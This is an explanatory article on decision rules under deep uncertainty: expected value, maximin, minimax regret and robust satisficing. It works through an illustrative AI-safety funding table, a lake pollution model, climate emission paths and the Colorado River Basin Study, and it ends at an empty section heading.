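# Robust decision making and minimax regret in AI strategy

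## Rules for choosing when probabilities are disputed

Robust decision making (RDM) is a procedure for planning when nobody knows how likely the possible futures are, or when the people involved disagree about it. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, did much to develop it. Analysts who use RDM compute how several candidate plans would turn out in many futures, rather than starting from a forecast, and look for a plan that does tolerably well in most of them. Minimax regret is an older and much simpler rule for picking one option from a table. It selects the option whose worst shortfall against the best available choice in the same future is smallest.

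Water agencies and flood planners have used robust decision making (RDM), and Britain's electricity grid planners use minimax regret, which they call least worst regret. Both methods could also be used for AI strategy, meaning how governments, AI developers and funders decide to prepare for more capable AI systems. Those decisions depend heavily on when such systems will arrive and how they will behave, and well-informed people disagree about both.

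### Deep uncertainty and ordinary risk

An insurer with ten thousand fire policies does not know which houses will burn, but it can estimate from past claims how many will, and nobody seriously disputes the estimate. This is ordinary risk, meaning an uncertain outcome with known probabilities. The economist Frank Knight distinguished such calculable risk from incalculable uncertainty in 1921.

Informed forecasters disagree by decades about when general AI (roughly, systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do) will arrive. They have access to the same research and systems, so more of the same data may not bring them to agree. They differ on how far progress on today's tasks carries over to harder ones, and there are no past arrivals from which to calculate a frequency. Expertise has not settled the question in the past either. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial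 Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) quotes Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI research, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years.

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the key possibilities are. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of very long-term policy, gives this definition and adds that the parties may also disagree on how to value the outcomes. RAND's current page on the subject, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, uses nearly the same wording.

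Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel's *Deep Uncertainty* counts experts' failure to agree on probabilities as a case of deep uncertainty, even if each expert is confident. One forecaster may firmly believe there is a 70% probability that general AI will arrive within ten years, while another is just as sure the probability is 10%. If both sit on a board, the board has no agreed probability to use. It could average the two numbers, but whether it should is part of the debate over expected value, which researchers have tested on a model of a lake.

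Economists more often call deep uncertainty "ambiguity." Dominitz and Manski treat the two terms as synonyms, but they describe a narrower case than RAND's definition does, in which a decision maker can list the possible states of the world but does not attach probabilities to them. The rules below all require such a list, here called the scenario set, which contains every future included in the analysis. They also require a strategy menu (the full list of strategies under comparison) and a payoff for each strategy in each future. An analyst can fit a dispute about cause and effect into this frame by treating each rival theory as part of a separate future. A dispute about values is harder to fit in, because parties who value outcomes differently would assign different payoffs.

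### Four rules and one payoff table

Suppose a funder has one budget for AI safety and two ways to spend it, urgent work and patient work. Urgent work means protective measures for systems close to today's. Patient work means training researchers and building institutions, which take many years to become useful. Powerful AI may come early or late. The payoffs below are fictional units of benefit. A strategy's regret in a given future is the difference between its result and that of the best available strategy for that future.

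| Strategy | Payoff if early | Payoff if late | Regret if early | Regret if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent work | 60 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Patient work | 30 | 70 | 30 | 0 |

Write $A$ for the strategy menu, $S$ for the scenario set, and $U(a,s)$ for the payoff of strategy $a$ in future $s$.

Before using any rule, a decision maker can eliminate dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski report near consensus on this step but no consensus on how to choose among the remaining strategies. Here neither urgent nor patient work is dominated, since urgent work is better if AI comes early and patient work is better if it comes late. *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* (Doss-Gollin, 2026), a university lecture on these rules, attributes disagreements between them to this kind of reversal in which strategy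 is better.

**Expected value** is the average of a strategy's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities $p(s)$. The rule is to choose the strategy with the highest average:

$$\max_{a \in A} \sum_{s \in S} p(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Let $p$ be the probability of early arrival. Urgent work is worth $60p + 35(1-p) = 35 + 25p$, and patient work is worth $30p + 70(1-p) = 70 - 40p$. Urgent work is worth more when $65p > 35$, which means $p$ is above $7/13$, about 54%.

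The funder only has to resolve disagreements that cross that threshold. Advisers who put the probability of early arrival at 10% and 45% should both recommend patient work. Advisers at 45% and 65% are closer together but should recommend different work, so the funder has to resolve their disagreement before making the grant. A funder who gives up on probabilities and weights the two futures equally gets 47.5 for urgent work and 50 for patient work. But this doesn't avoid the dispute, because equal weighting is itself an assumption about likelihood, as Doss-Gollin points out.

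**Maximin** is the rule of choosing the strategy whose worst result is best:

$$\max_{a \in A}\; \min_{s \in S}\; U(a,s)$$

The worst result of urgent work is 35 and the worst result of patient work is 30, so the funder chooses urgent work. This choice doesn't depend on probabilities or on most of the payoffs. If the payoff of patient work in the late future were 700 instead of 70, the funder would still choose urgent work.

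The statistician Abraham Wald is credited with maximin. He built a general theory of statistical decisions around it in the 1940s and set it out in full in *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950). He worked with losses, so his version minimises the largest loss. The idea came from the theory of two-player games. A statistician who knows nothing about the true state of the world might reasonably act as though an opponent had chosen that state to do the most damage. Wald made only a modest case for the rule. He called it a reasonable solution when a prior probability distribution does not exist or is unknown, and he valued it at least as much for the theorems it helped him prove.

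**Minimax regret** is the rule of choosing the strategy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{a \in A}\; \max_{s \in S}\; \Big[\max_{a' \in A} U(a',s) - U(a,s)\Big]$$

If the funder chooses urgent work and AI arrives late, the payoff is 35 when patient work would have paid 70, a regret of 35. If the funder chooses patient work and AI arrives early, the payoff is 30 when urgent work would have paid 60, a regret of 30. Minimax regret therefore favours patient work, but only by a small margin. If patient work paid 64 in the late future, the rule would favour urgent work.

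The two rules disagree because maximin compares 35 in one future with 30 in another, as if both futures offered the same opportunities, while minimax regret compares each result with the best the funder could have achieved in that future. Suppose an unrelated misfortune makes late arrival worse by 40 units whatever the funder does. The late payoffs fall to −5 and 30, and maximin now favours patient work. The regrets and the 54% threshold for expected value stay the same, because the misfortune doesn't change what the funder can achieve by choosing one strategy over the other. It is an advantage of minimax regret that misfortunes outside the funder's control don't affect it, but this becomes a drawback when the absolute level matters, for example when anything below zero means ruin.

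The statistician Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (Savage, 1951), a review of Wald's book. According to Dominitz and Manski, he objected to the pessimism of looking only at worst cases. His defence of the rule in the same review fits the problem of disputed forecasts fairly well. He thought a single person does not need the rule, because a person always has degrees of belief that can serve as probabilities, but a group that has to act together may need it, because no member's beliefs have an obvious claim to prevail over the others'. He later put minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the frequentist school, which treats probability as long-run frequency, in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972).

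The funder could also average regret across futures instead of looking at the largest, which leads to the same choice as maximizing expected value. At even odds, average regret is 17.5 for urgent work and 15 for patient work, and the same 54% threshold separates the two choices. A funder who could learn the arrival date before choosing would collect 60 or 70, an average of 65, compared with 50 from choosing patient work without knowing the date. A perfect forecast would therefore be worth 15 units at even odds, the most that any forecasting project could be worth to this funder.

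**Robust satisficing** is the rule of choosing the strategy that meets a stated minimum in the widest range of futures. With a minimum of $\tau$ and a finite list of futures, the score to maximise is the share of futures in which the strategy passes:

$$D(a) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[\,U(a,s) \ge \tau\,\big]$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of futures, and the bracketed term is 1 when the payoff reaches the minimum and 0 otherwise. If the funder requires at least 35, urgent work passes in both futures and patient work only in the late one, so the funder chooses urgent work. This choice depends on the minimum. At 30 or less, both strategies pass in both futures. Above 35 and up to 60, each passes in one future, so the rule ranks them equally. Between 60 and 70, only patient work passes. The rule makes most sense when the minimum comes from outside the analysis, as with the height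 of a levee or an agency's budget limit. A research funder has no comparably firm limit and would have to justify the number it chose.

Counting the futures in which a plan passes still involves implicit probabilities, because sampling some futures more densely than others gives them more weight. Doss-Gollin gives a hypothetical dike that passes in 70% of futures when an analyst samples sea-level rise evenly between 0 and 2 metres, and in 90% when the samples cluster between 0.3 and 0.7 metres, even though the dike and the threshold are the same.

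The funder's table has no middle option. Doss-Gollin works through an example with one, a choice among three dike heights under low, medium and high sea-level rise, with payoffs in millions of dollars of net benefit. The medium dike pays 3, 4 and 1. The low dike pays 9 if the sea rises little and loses 6 if it rises a lot, while the high dike loses 2 in the mild case and gains 8 in the severe one. Maximin, minimax regret and robust satisficing with a minimum of 1 all choose the medium dike. Only the equally weighted average favours the high dike, at 3 against about 2.7 for the medium one. A compromise option can thus make the cautious rules agree. It can also look better than it is, because a design that pays 2 in every future scores well on maximin and passes any minimum up to 2, yet may not be the best choice in any future. The recommendation depends on which strategies and scenarios are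 included, as British grid planners have found in practice.

### From rules to a procedure

RAND's work grew out of policy problems for which nobody could confidently write down a table like the funder's. In the early 1990s, as Lempert and Popper recall, they were working separately on climate change and on the move of eastern Europe's communist societies to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how imperfect computer models could inform policy, particularly in preparing for the next war rather than the last one. People at RAND had argued over that question for years. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falklands, sceptics there challenged the advocates of combat simulations to predict the war. The advocates declined, saying that their models existed to give insight.

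RDM is therefore a process, not a fifth rule. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes it as a set of concepts, processes and tools. People propose strategies, use a computer to search for futures in which those strategies do badly, and then revise them. The Colorado River study shows these steps in detail. They can compare strategies using any of the four rules. Lempert and colleagues ask for a strategy that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. This leaves the exact measure open, so the parties usually have to settle it when they frame the problem. Some analysts use minimax regret. Others compute expected values under many rival probability distributions and see which strategy wins under most of them. A common choice is to apply satisficing to regret, by looking for the strategy whose regret stays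 under a ceiling in the most futures. With a ceiling of 30, the funder would choose patient work, because urgent work exceeds it if AI comes late. Requiring a minimum payoff of 35 led to urgent work from the same table, so calling a strategy "robust" means little without naming the measure. Since urgent work disappoints when AI comes late and patient work disappoints when it comes early, an RDM analyst would also try to design a third strategy, perhaps patient work with a reserve that the funder releases if early arrival starts to look likely.

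## Robust, optimal and precautionary strategies for a polluted lake

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared robust strategies with optimal and precautionary ones on a problem small enough to simulate in full. A village beside a clear lake must decide how much pollution to allow. Its residents want economic development, but development adds phosphorus to the water, and above some concentration the lake can suddenly turn cloudy and stay that way. Nobody knows where that threshold is, and the residents disagree about both where it lies and how much growth they would give up for clean water.

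One rival strategy maximizes expected utility, which is expected value with outcomes scored by how good or bad they are for the village. The other follows the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid actions that could do serious or irreversible harm even when the science is unsettled.

### How the lake tips

ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), an exercise for a university course, rebuilds the model in code and sets out its equations. If $X_t$ is the phosphorus concentration in year $t$ and $L_t$ is the pollution the village allows, the next year's concentration is

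$$X_{t+1} = \begin{cases} B X_t + b_t + L_t & \text{if } X_t < X^{\text{crit}} \\ B X_t + b_t + L_t + r & \text{if } X_t \ge X^{\text{crit}} \end{cases}$$

Here $B$ is the share of phosphorus that stays in the lake from one year to the next (0.2), and $b_t$ is the natural inflow, which is random with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Once the concentration reaches the threshold $X^{\text{crit}}$, the lake also recycles phosphorus, which adds $r = 0.25$ every year.

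That extra term can make the damage permanent. With no pollution, a clear lake settles at a concentration of $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$, and a cloudy one at $0.35/0.8$, or about 0.44. If the threshold is 0.6, a cloudy lake will drop below it and clear once the village stops polluting. If the threshold is 0.3, a cloudy lake will stay cloudy even if the village never pollutes again.

The village gains one unit of utility for each unit of pollution, because pollution comes with economic activity, and loses 10 units for every year the lake is cloudy. It also loses a small extra amount when it cuts pollution from one year to the next. Future utility is discounted at 3% a year.

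A strategy consists of three numbers: the starting level of pollution, the largest increase allowed in any year, and a safety margin $S$. While the lake is clear, the village moves towards the target

$$L^{\text{target}} = (1-B)\,\hat{X}^{\text{crit}} - \bar{b} - S\omega$$

where $\hat{X}^{\text{crit}}$ is its current estimate of the threshold, $\bar{b}$ is the average natural inflow and $\omega$ is the standard deviation of that inflow. Without the last term, the target would be the pollution level that holds the lake exactly at the estimated threshold. The village updates its estimate every year, but its observations are very noisy unless the concentration is already close to the real threshold. It therefore learns most about the danger by getting near it.

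To find the optimal strategy, the village needs a probability distribution for the threshold. Evidence from nearby lakes puts the threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, and the best guess is a bell curve centred on 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.138. If the residents trust this distribution completely, Strategy A maximises their expected utility. It starts pollution at 0.31, raises it by at most 0.027 a year and keeps a margin of 2.8 standard deviations. At an estimated threshold of 0.8, its target is about 0.43.

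Under a strict reading of the precautionary principle, the village would plan for a threshold of 0.3. With the same margin, it could allow only about 0.03 of pollution a year, compared with about 0.51 if it knew the threshold was 0.9. Critics often complain that the principle gives no way of deciding how much development a given amount of safety is worth. Regret measures the loss from allowing too little pollution as well as the loss from allowing too much.

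### When robustness beats the optimum

Suppose the true threshold is 0.3. In its first year, Strategy A raises the lake's pollution level from 0.125 to about 0.435, so the lake tips before the village has learned anything useful. The residents then revise their estimate and cut pollution sharply, but too late to make the lake clear again.

ENGS 199.20 compares Strategy A with the much more cautious Strategy G, which starts at 0.01 and keeps a margin of 5.8 standard deviations. The table gives average discounted utility over a century.

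| Strategy | Utility if threshold is 0.3 | Utility if threshold is 0.9 | Regret at 0.3 | Regret at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (optimal for the best guess) | −310.8 | 15.2 | 293.4 | 0 |
| G (cautious) | −17.4 | 7.3 | 0 | 8.0 |

These figures come from the course's instructor, who could not fully reproduce Lempert and Collins's results and had to estimate Strategy G from a graph. But the village loses 8 units by being too cautious and nearly 300 by not being cautious enough, so moderate errors in the figures would not change which mistake is worse.

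Lempert and Collins tested three definitions of robustness. One trades some optimal performance for less sensitivity to assumptions, by giving each strategy $s$ the score

$$V(s) = z\,R_{\text{guess}}(s) + (1-z)\,R_{\text{bad}}(s)$$

Here $z$ is the village's confidence in its best guess, $R_{\text{guess}}(s)$ is the strategy's average regret if that guess is the right distribution, and $R_{\text{bad}}(s)$ is its average regret under the least favourable distribution. Lower scores are better. At $z = 1$ this ranks strategies just as expected utility does. If A and G are the only options, and the two thresholds in the table represent the two distributions, A scores $293.4(1-z)$ and G scores $8.0z$. Strategy A wins only if the residents are more than 97% confident in their best guess (odds of about 37 to 1).

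Robustness can also be defined as satisficing, or performing acceptably, over a wide range of futures. Lempert and Collins treated regret of up to 12 as acceptable, a cutoff described as arbitrary in ENGS 199.20. In the course's version, Strategy A's regret exceeds 12 when the lake's threshold is below 0.6, while Strategy G's regret stays within 12 at every threshold tested. With a cutoff of 7, G would fail at a threshold of 0.9, so the choice of cutoff affects the comparison.

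The remaining definition is keeping options open. A village that starts with little pollution can allow more later, but if the lake has a low threshold and the village pollutes past it, the village can no longer have a clear lake.

All three definitions led Lempert and Collins to similar strategies. They concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough. Going by the 37-to-1 calculation, any real doubt about the evidence from nearby lakes makes the uncertainty deep enough. The set of options matters because the village needs something between heavy pollution and almost none. If the only alternative to Strategy A were to ban development, the village would have to give up much more for robustness, and residents who were fairly sure of a high threshold would have good reason to refuse.

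### The case for expected value

The lake example doesn't show that expected value is a bad rule. With two strategies and two thresholds, weighting regret by confidence is an expected-value calculation. A resident who maximises expected utility and gives a threshold of 0.3 a probability of 3% will choose Strategy G. Strategy A does so badly because the best-guess bell curve practically excludes that threshold, putting less than one chance in a thousand below 0.35. A defender of expected value can reasonably say that the village should have used better probabilities.

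Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, quote the philosopher John Broome, who gives similar advice on climate policy: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded". Broome accepts that the evidence doesn't determine the probabilities, and tells policymakers to estimate them as best they can. Policymakers can always produce some number. A village that picks Strategy A over Strategy G is acting as though the odds were better than 37 to 1, even if nobody has stated them.

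Coherence arguments are meant to justify the theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. One of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, implies that if you would prefer G whether you learned that the threshold was low or that it was high, you should prefer G now. A related argument uses bets. Someone who pays 60 for a ticket worth 100 if the threshold is below 0.6, and another 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it isn't, will lose 20 whatever the threshold is. People whose betting prices follow the laws of probability can't be led into a sure loss like this.

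These arguments are strong against inconsistency but weaker against someone who declines to name one price for both buying and selling a ticket. A resident who would buy the first ticket at 10 and sell it only at 50 can't be trapped in this way either. Savage's axioms also require a person to be able to rank any two strategies, which people facing deep uncertainty say they can't do and a divided village can't do as a group. And coherence alone doesn't determine which probabilities the residents should hold, since the best guess that leads to Strategy A is also coherent.

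A harder objection to answer is that planners who leave probabilities out are just hiding them in their choice of futures. ENGS 199.20 tests seven thresholds, evenly spaced from 0.3 to 0.9. Three of them are below 0.6, so counting all seven equally gives a threshold in that range a weight of 43%. The scientists' bell curve gives it less than 10%. Strategy A therefore keeps its regret acceptable in four of the seven futures, but with a probability above 90% under the bell curve. Mogensen and Thorstad trace this problem to an early paper on robustness by Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta (1972), who measured a first decision by the share of acceptable long-run plans it left open. Rosenhead and colleagues themselves noted that their measure was equivalent to expected value with equal probabilities, if every acceptable outcome counts as 1 and every other as 0.

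### A defence based on voting

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad begin their defence of robust satisficing with the worry that a policy can be optimal on someone's best guess and still have catastrophic expected results on other probabilities that the evidence allows. Improving the village's best guess doesn't remove this worry, because the evidence may not favour any one distribution over the rest. They point out that cautious rules have a related fault, since a planner who judges each strategy only by its lowest expected utility across the permitted distributions lets a single extreme distribution determine the choice.

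They propose treating each distribution that the evidence allows as a voter. Under one possible rule, each voter names only its top strategy, as in most national elections, but similar strategies can then split the vote. Suppose 60% of the voters favour a carbon tax combined with a technology subsidy, and 40% favour a tax alone. If the planner lists two versions of the combined policy, with larger and smaller subsidies, its supporters may divide evenly, and the tax alone will win by 40% to 30% for each version. Robust satisficing works like approval voting. Each voter approves every strategy whose expected result is good enough, so a voter who likes one version of the combined policy can approve both.

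This only works if "good enough" is an absolute standard. Lempert and Collins's ceiling on regret is relative, since adding a better strategy to the options increases the regret of the others. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the way RDM researchers usually set the standard. Their other reason is that a catastrophe is still a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. If no available strategy could save the lake, every strategy might have little or no regret in that future, even though the village would lose its lake.

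The voting analogy also has a problem with hidden probabilities. To say that most distributions favour a strategy, an analyst needs a way to measure how many there are. Savage objected that anyone who puts probabilities on distributions has in effect adopted a single distribution, their weighted average. If one adviser puts the chance of a low threshold at 1% and another puts it at 9%, a village that weights them equally has put it at 5%. Mogensen and Thorstad offer the reply that the distributions need not be rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is correct, but may together describe the vague opinion that weak evidence justifies. They doubt how convincing this is, partly because RDM researchers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also fails when analysts count futures rather than distributions, because exactly one future will happen.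 RDM analysts usually do count futures, so the reply suits common practice less well than the version Mogensen and Thorstad constructed.

The method was too new in 2020 to have a track record on long-term policy, so they judged it on its reasoning. They concede that another voting rule, one with no pass mark, might be better than approval voting.

Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that comparing decision rules misses much of what these methods are for. A decision rule can only be applied to a finished table of strategies, futures and outcomes. Philosophers have mostly studied how to choose from such a table, while RDM and similar methods help people build it. One of his examples is a simplified study of Boston's reservoirs by Brown and colleagues (2012). They set a goal of a 95% chance of meeting demand in any given year, then worked out which combinations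 of temperature and rainfall would cause the existing reservoirs to miss it. This sorted a huge range of possible climates into two groups, those that were too dry and those that were wet enough. Scientists then only had to judge how likely each group was, which they can do more credibly than they can forecast the local climate in detail.

The village could do the same. If Strategy A causes unacceptable regret only when the threshold is below 0.6, residents can stop arguing over whether it is 0.7 or 0.8 and spend their money on finding out whether it is below 0.6. Helgeson notes that this simplification has drawbacks, since "too dry" covers both slight and severe shortages, and a division that suits one strategy may not suit another. Someone who believes in expected value could still build the table this way and then use probabilities to choose from it, so to that extent the two camps disagree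 only about the last step of a process they could share.

*Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (Lempert and Turner, 2020) uses the lake to study people who disagree about what the problem is.

### Why measures of robustness disagree

The three definitions agreed about the lake partly by luck. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) reviews several comparisons that came out differently. Herman and colleagues (2015) compared two measures based on regret with two based on satisficing, and found that the choice of measure could significantly change which option ranked best, although the two regret measures tended to agree with each other. Giuliani and Castelletti (2016) compared five classical rules, including maximin, minimax regret and equal weighting. They warned that planners who pick a measure that doesn't match their attitude to risk can underestimate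 how well a system will perform.

McPhail and colleagues explain the disagreements by breaking every measure into three choices. The analyst first chooses what to record for each future, which may be the result itself, the regret, or whether the strategy passed. The second choice is which futures to use, perhaps only the worst one or perhaps all of them. The third is how to combine them, for instance by taking an average or measuring how widely the results vary. Maximin and minimax regret differ only in what they record, but that can change which future determines a strategy's score. McPhail and colleagues tested this account on water supply in Adelaide, the operation of Lake Como in Italy and flood protection on an imaginary Dutch river, and report that the cases supported it.

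In the lake table, maximin and minimax regret both favour Strategy G, and only an optimist who judged each strategy by its best possible result would choose Strategy A. The two measures agree because a permanently cloudy lake outweighs everything else in the table. They are more likely to differ when a decision could go wrong in several moderate ways.

### Robust rules and oversimplified models

Supporters of robust methods also have a practical argument. Every model leaves things out, so the strategy that performs best in a model is likely to depend on that model's mistakes. A strategy that does tolerably well under many assumptions should suffer less from such mistakes.

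Work on the lake supports part of this. According to *The Lake Problem*, an online guide to the model, Peterson, Carpenter and Brock (2003) had already shown that people maximising expected utility can cause repeated collapses when they are uncertain about the threshold. In *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, Singh, Reed and Keller (2015) tested a strategy that maximised expected utility under one distribution and found that it did severely worse under others on every objective they measured. They found strategies that held up better, but they had also replaced the single utility score with several separate objectives, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the robust rule. *On considering robustness in the search phase of robust decision making* (2020) compared three search methods on the lake. The more a method took robustness into account during the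 search, the better its strategies did when retested across many futures, but the worse they did in the individual futures used for reference.

All these tests vary the assumptions within one basic model. None of the futures they include has a lake that stores phosphorus in its sediment for decades and then releases it. If the real lake does this, a strategy that passed every test may still fail. The evidence therefore supports robust rules as protection against wrong parameter values, but it is much weaker evidence that they protect against errors in the model's structure.

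Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, went further by varying the structure of the model. They combined five projections of population, economic growth and emissions with two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the economic damage from warming, making 100 climate-economy models. They computed the best path for cutting carbon dioxide emissions in each model, then tested all 100 paths in all 100 models. The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches zero emissions by 2050 and then removes carbon dioxide from the air. About 80% of the candidate paths reach zero only after 2050. When the researchers instead gave every model equal probability and maximised expected welfare, the path reached zero nearly thirty years later than the minimax regret path.

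The reason is an imbalance like the one in the lake. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes about four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst case. The worst cases come mostly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth instead of reducing output in a single year.

Those models also need the most care. When extended over several centuries, the growth-based damage estimate gives some cold countries gains of thousands of times their baseline GDP, so Rennels and colleagues capped gains at 500% and losses at 100%. Minimax regret depends on the most extreme entry in the table, and models are often least reliable at the extremes. In such cases the rule can increase the influence of a modelling error, contrary to the practical argument.

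Rennels and colleagues also looked for the path with the lowest mean regret, to check whether their result depended on the worst cases. This path is almost the same as the minimax path until 2050, when both reach zero, but it puts off removing carbon dioxide from the air for several decades. They take the similarity before 2050 as a sign that the near-term result doesn't depend much on how regret is measured.

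The check has a further implication, because minimising average regret leads to the same choice as maximising expected value, as it did for the funder choosing between urgent and patient work. The algebra shows why. Let $W(x,s)$ be the welfare from path $x$ in model $s$, and $W^*(s)$ the best achievable welfare in that model. Mean regret is then

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{s} \big[W^*(s) - W(x,s)\big] = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{s} W^*(s) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{s} W(x,s)$$

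The first term on the right is the same for every path, so their ranking depends only on expected welfare. Among the 100 candidates, the path with the highest expected value under equal probabilities therefore also reaches zero by 2050. The later date comes from an extra path that Rennels and colleagues optimised separately and left out of the regret comparison. That optimisation used the same objective and weights as the mean-regret check, but a different set of paths. The gap of nearly thirty years therefore can't be attributed to regret aversion alone. Adding the extra path to the candidates and calculating its maximum regret would show how much of the gap is due to the decision rule.

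None of the 100 paths changes as evidence comes in, although policymakers will learn a good deal about climate damage before 2050. The villagers, by contrast, revise their estimate every year. *On considering robustness in the search phase of robust decision making* found that adaptive strategies were more robust.

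## Water planning on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico, and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. A 1922 compact among the states gives 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year to the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same amount to the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot covers an acre one foot deep and is about 1,230 cubic metres. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 maf a year. These claims add up to 16.5 maf a year, but since 2000 the river has carried an average of a little over 12 maf.

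In 2010 the seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the large dams, began the Colorado River Basin Study. They wanted to know whether the river would have enough water to meet obligations until 2060, but they had no agreed forecast of its flow. Reclamation asked RAND to try RDM, then adopted the method for the study's work on vulnerability and adaptation. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (Groves et al., 2013) describes RAND's part in the study.

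### Framing the decision

The parties to an RDM study start by working together to list four kinds of information, labeled X, L, R and M. X is the uncertainties outside the planners' control, and L is the levers, or actions they could take. R is the relationships that connect actions to outcomes, usually a computer model, and M is the measures of success. Each run of the model computes the results of one strategy under one set of uncertainties, so $M = R(X, L)$.

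| Letter | What the Basin Study included |
|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | Future river flows, six scenarios of water demand, two scenarios of how the reservoirs operate |
| L: levers | Conservation in cities and on farms, wastewater reuse, desalination, watershed management |
| R: relationships | Reclamation's planning model of the river, its users and 12 reservoirs, run month by month from 2012 to 2060 |
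| M: measures | Water deliveries, hydropower, ecosystems, recreation |

Most of the analysis used two measures of water delivery. The Upper Basin passed if the flow it sent downstream averaged at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year over every ten-year period. The Lower Basin passed if Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, stayed above an elevation of 1,000 feet, roughly the height of the lower of Las Vegas's two water intakes at the time.

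This framing lets people who disagree about the climate take part in the same analysis. A state that thinks the projections are too dry doesn't have to win that argument first, because the analysts can include wetter futures too. The parties still have to agree on what counts as failure, and a different threshold elevation for Lake Mead would have produced a different list of failures.

### Simulating 23,508 futures

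Reclamation combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six demand scenarios and two operating scenarios to make 23,508 futures. The gauge record supplied 103 of the sequences, and climate models supplied 112. The other 1,744 came from tree rings, which show roughly how wet or dry each year was for more than a thousand years.

Climate models therefore account for less than 6% of the futures. Counting every future equally would have given the past climate a weight of 94%, the same problem as with the lake's evenly spaced thresholds. One way to avoid this is to report results separately for different kinds of future, as the study did when it compared strategies.

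The analysts first tested the existing plan and found that both basins missed their delivery goals in many of the futures. To show planners what to prepare for, they then looked for what those futures had in common.

### Scenario discovery

Scenario discovery is a statistical search through simulated futures for the few conditions under which a strategy tends to fail. Each future can be plotted as a point in a space with one dimension for every uncertainty, and coloured red if the strategy fails there. The analyst looks for a box that contains most of the red points and few others. The box is a short list of limits, such as "average flow below this level and demand above that one", so people can discuss it without knowing any statistics.

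Two numbers describe how good a box is:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{failures inside the box}}{\text{all failures}} \qquad \text{density} = \frac{\text{failures inside the box}}{\text{all futures inside the box}}$$

A common way to find such boxes is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. Suppose a water plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. PRIM begins with a box around all 1,000, with 100% coverage and 20% density. It then tests cutting a slice, say 5% of the futures, from each side of the box in turn. If none of the 50 wettest futures is a failure, cutting them leaves 200 failures among 950 futures, a density of 21.1%. If 5 of the 50 futures with the lowest demand are failures, cutting those instead leaves 195 among 950, or 20.5%. PRIM makes the cut that raises density most, here the wettest futures, and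 repeats this on the smaller box.

PRIM is "patient" because it removes only a little at a time. A greedier algorithm might immediately split the futures in half on rainfall and miss a more important combination of rainfall and demand. After cutting, PRIM tries moving the sides back out in case it has cut too far.

The result is a series of boxes, each smaller than the one before. In the invented example, it might include these:

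| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting box | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Wide | 400 | 190 | 95% | 48% |
| Medium | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Narrow | 90 | 88 | 44% | 98% |

A person has to choose among the boxes. The medium box misses 50 failures and includes 30 futures in which the plan works. A planner who wants early warning of nearly every failure might prefer the wide box despite its false alarms, while a board that has to justify expensive construction might prefer the narrow one. Analysts also consider how many limits define a box, since a scenario with two conditions is much easier to explain and monitor than one with seven.

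PRIM's boxes have sides parallel to the axes, so they often fit water shortages badly. A shortage usually depends on the gap between supply and demand, which puts the failures on one side of a diagonal line. A box's density is also easy to misread as a probability, but it depends on which futures the analyst included.

### What made the river system fail

For the Lower Basin, two conditions together marked failure. The first was an average flow below 15 maf a year at Lee Ferry, the point in northern Arizona where the compact divides the basins. The second was an eight-year drought with an average flow below 13 maf a year. In a climate like the past, below-average precipitation was enough to produce these flows. In the climate projections, which were all at least 2°F warmer, such flows could occur even with precipitation as high as 105% of the historical average.

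Reclamation called this scenario Low Historical Supply because such conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so managers could take it seriously without believing any climate model. According to a summary of RAND's findings reposted by Water Politics, deliveries throughout the basin would probably be threatened if conditions became even slightly worse.

The Upper Basin's failures occurred in a different scenario, which Reclamation called Declining Supply. Its pattern of falling flows appeared only in projections of the future climate. A state official who trusted the historical record more than the projections could therefore accept that the Lower Basin had a problem and still doubt that the Upper Basin did.

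### Four portfolios and a simulated manager

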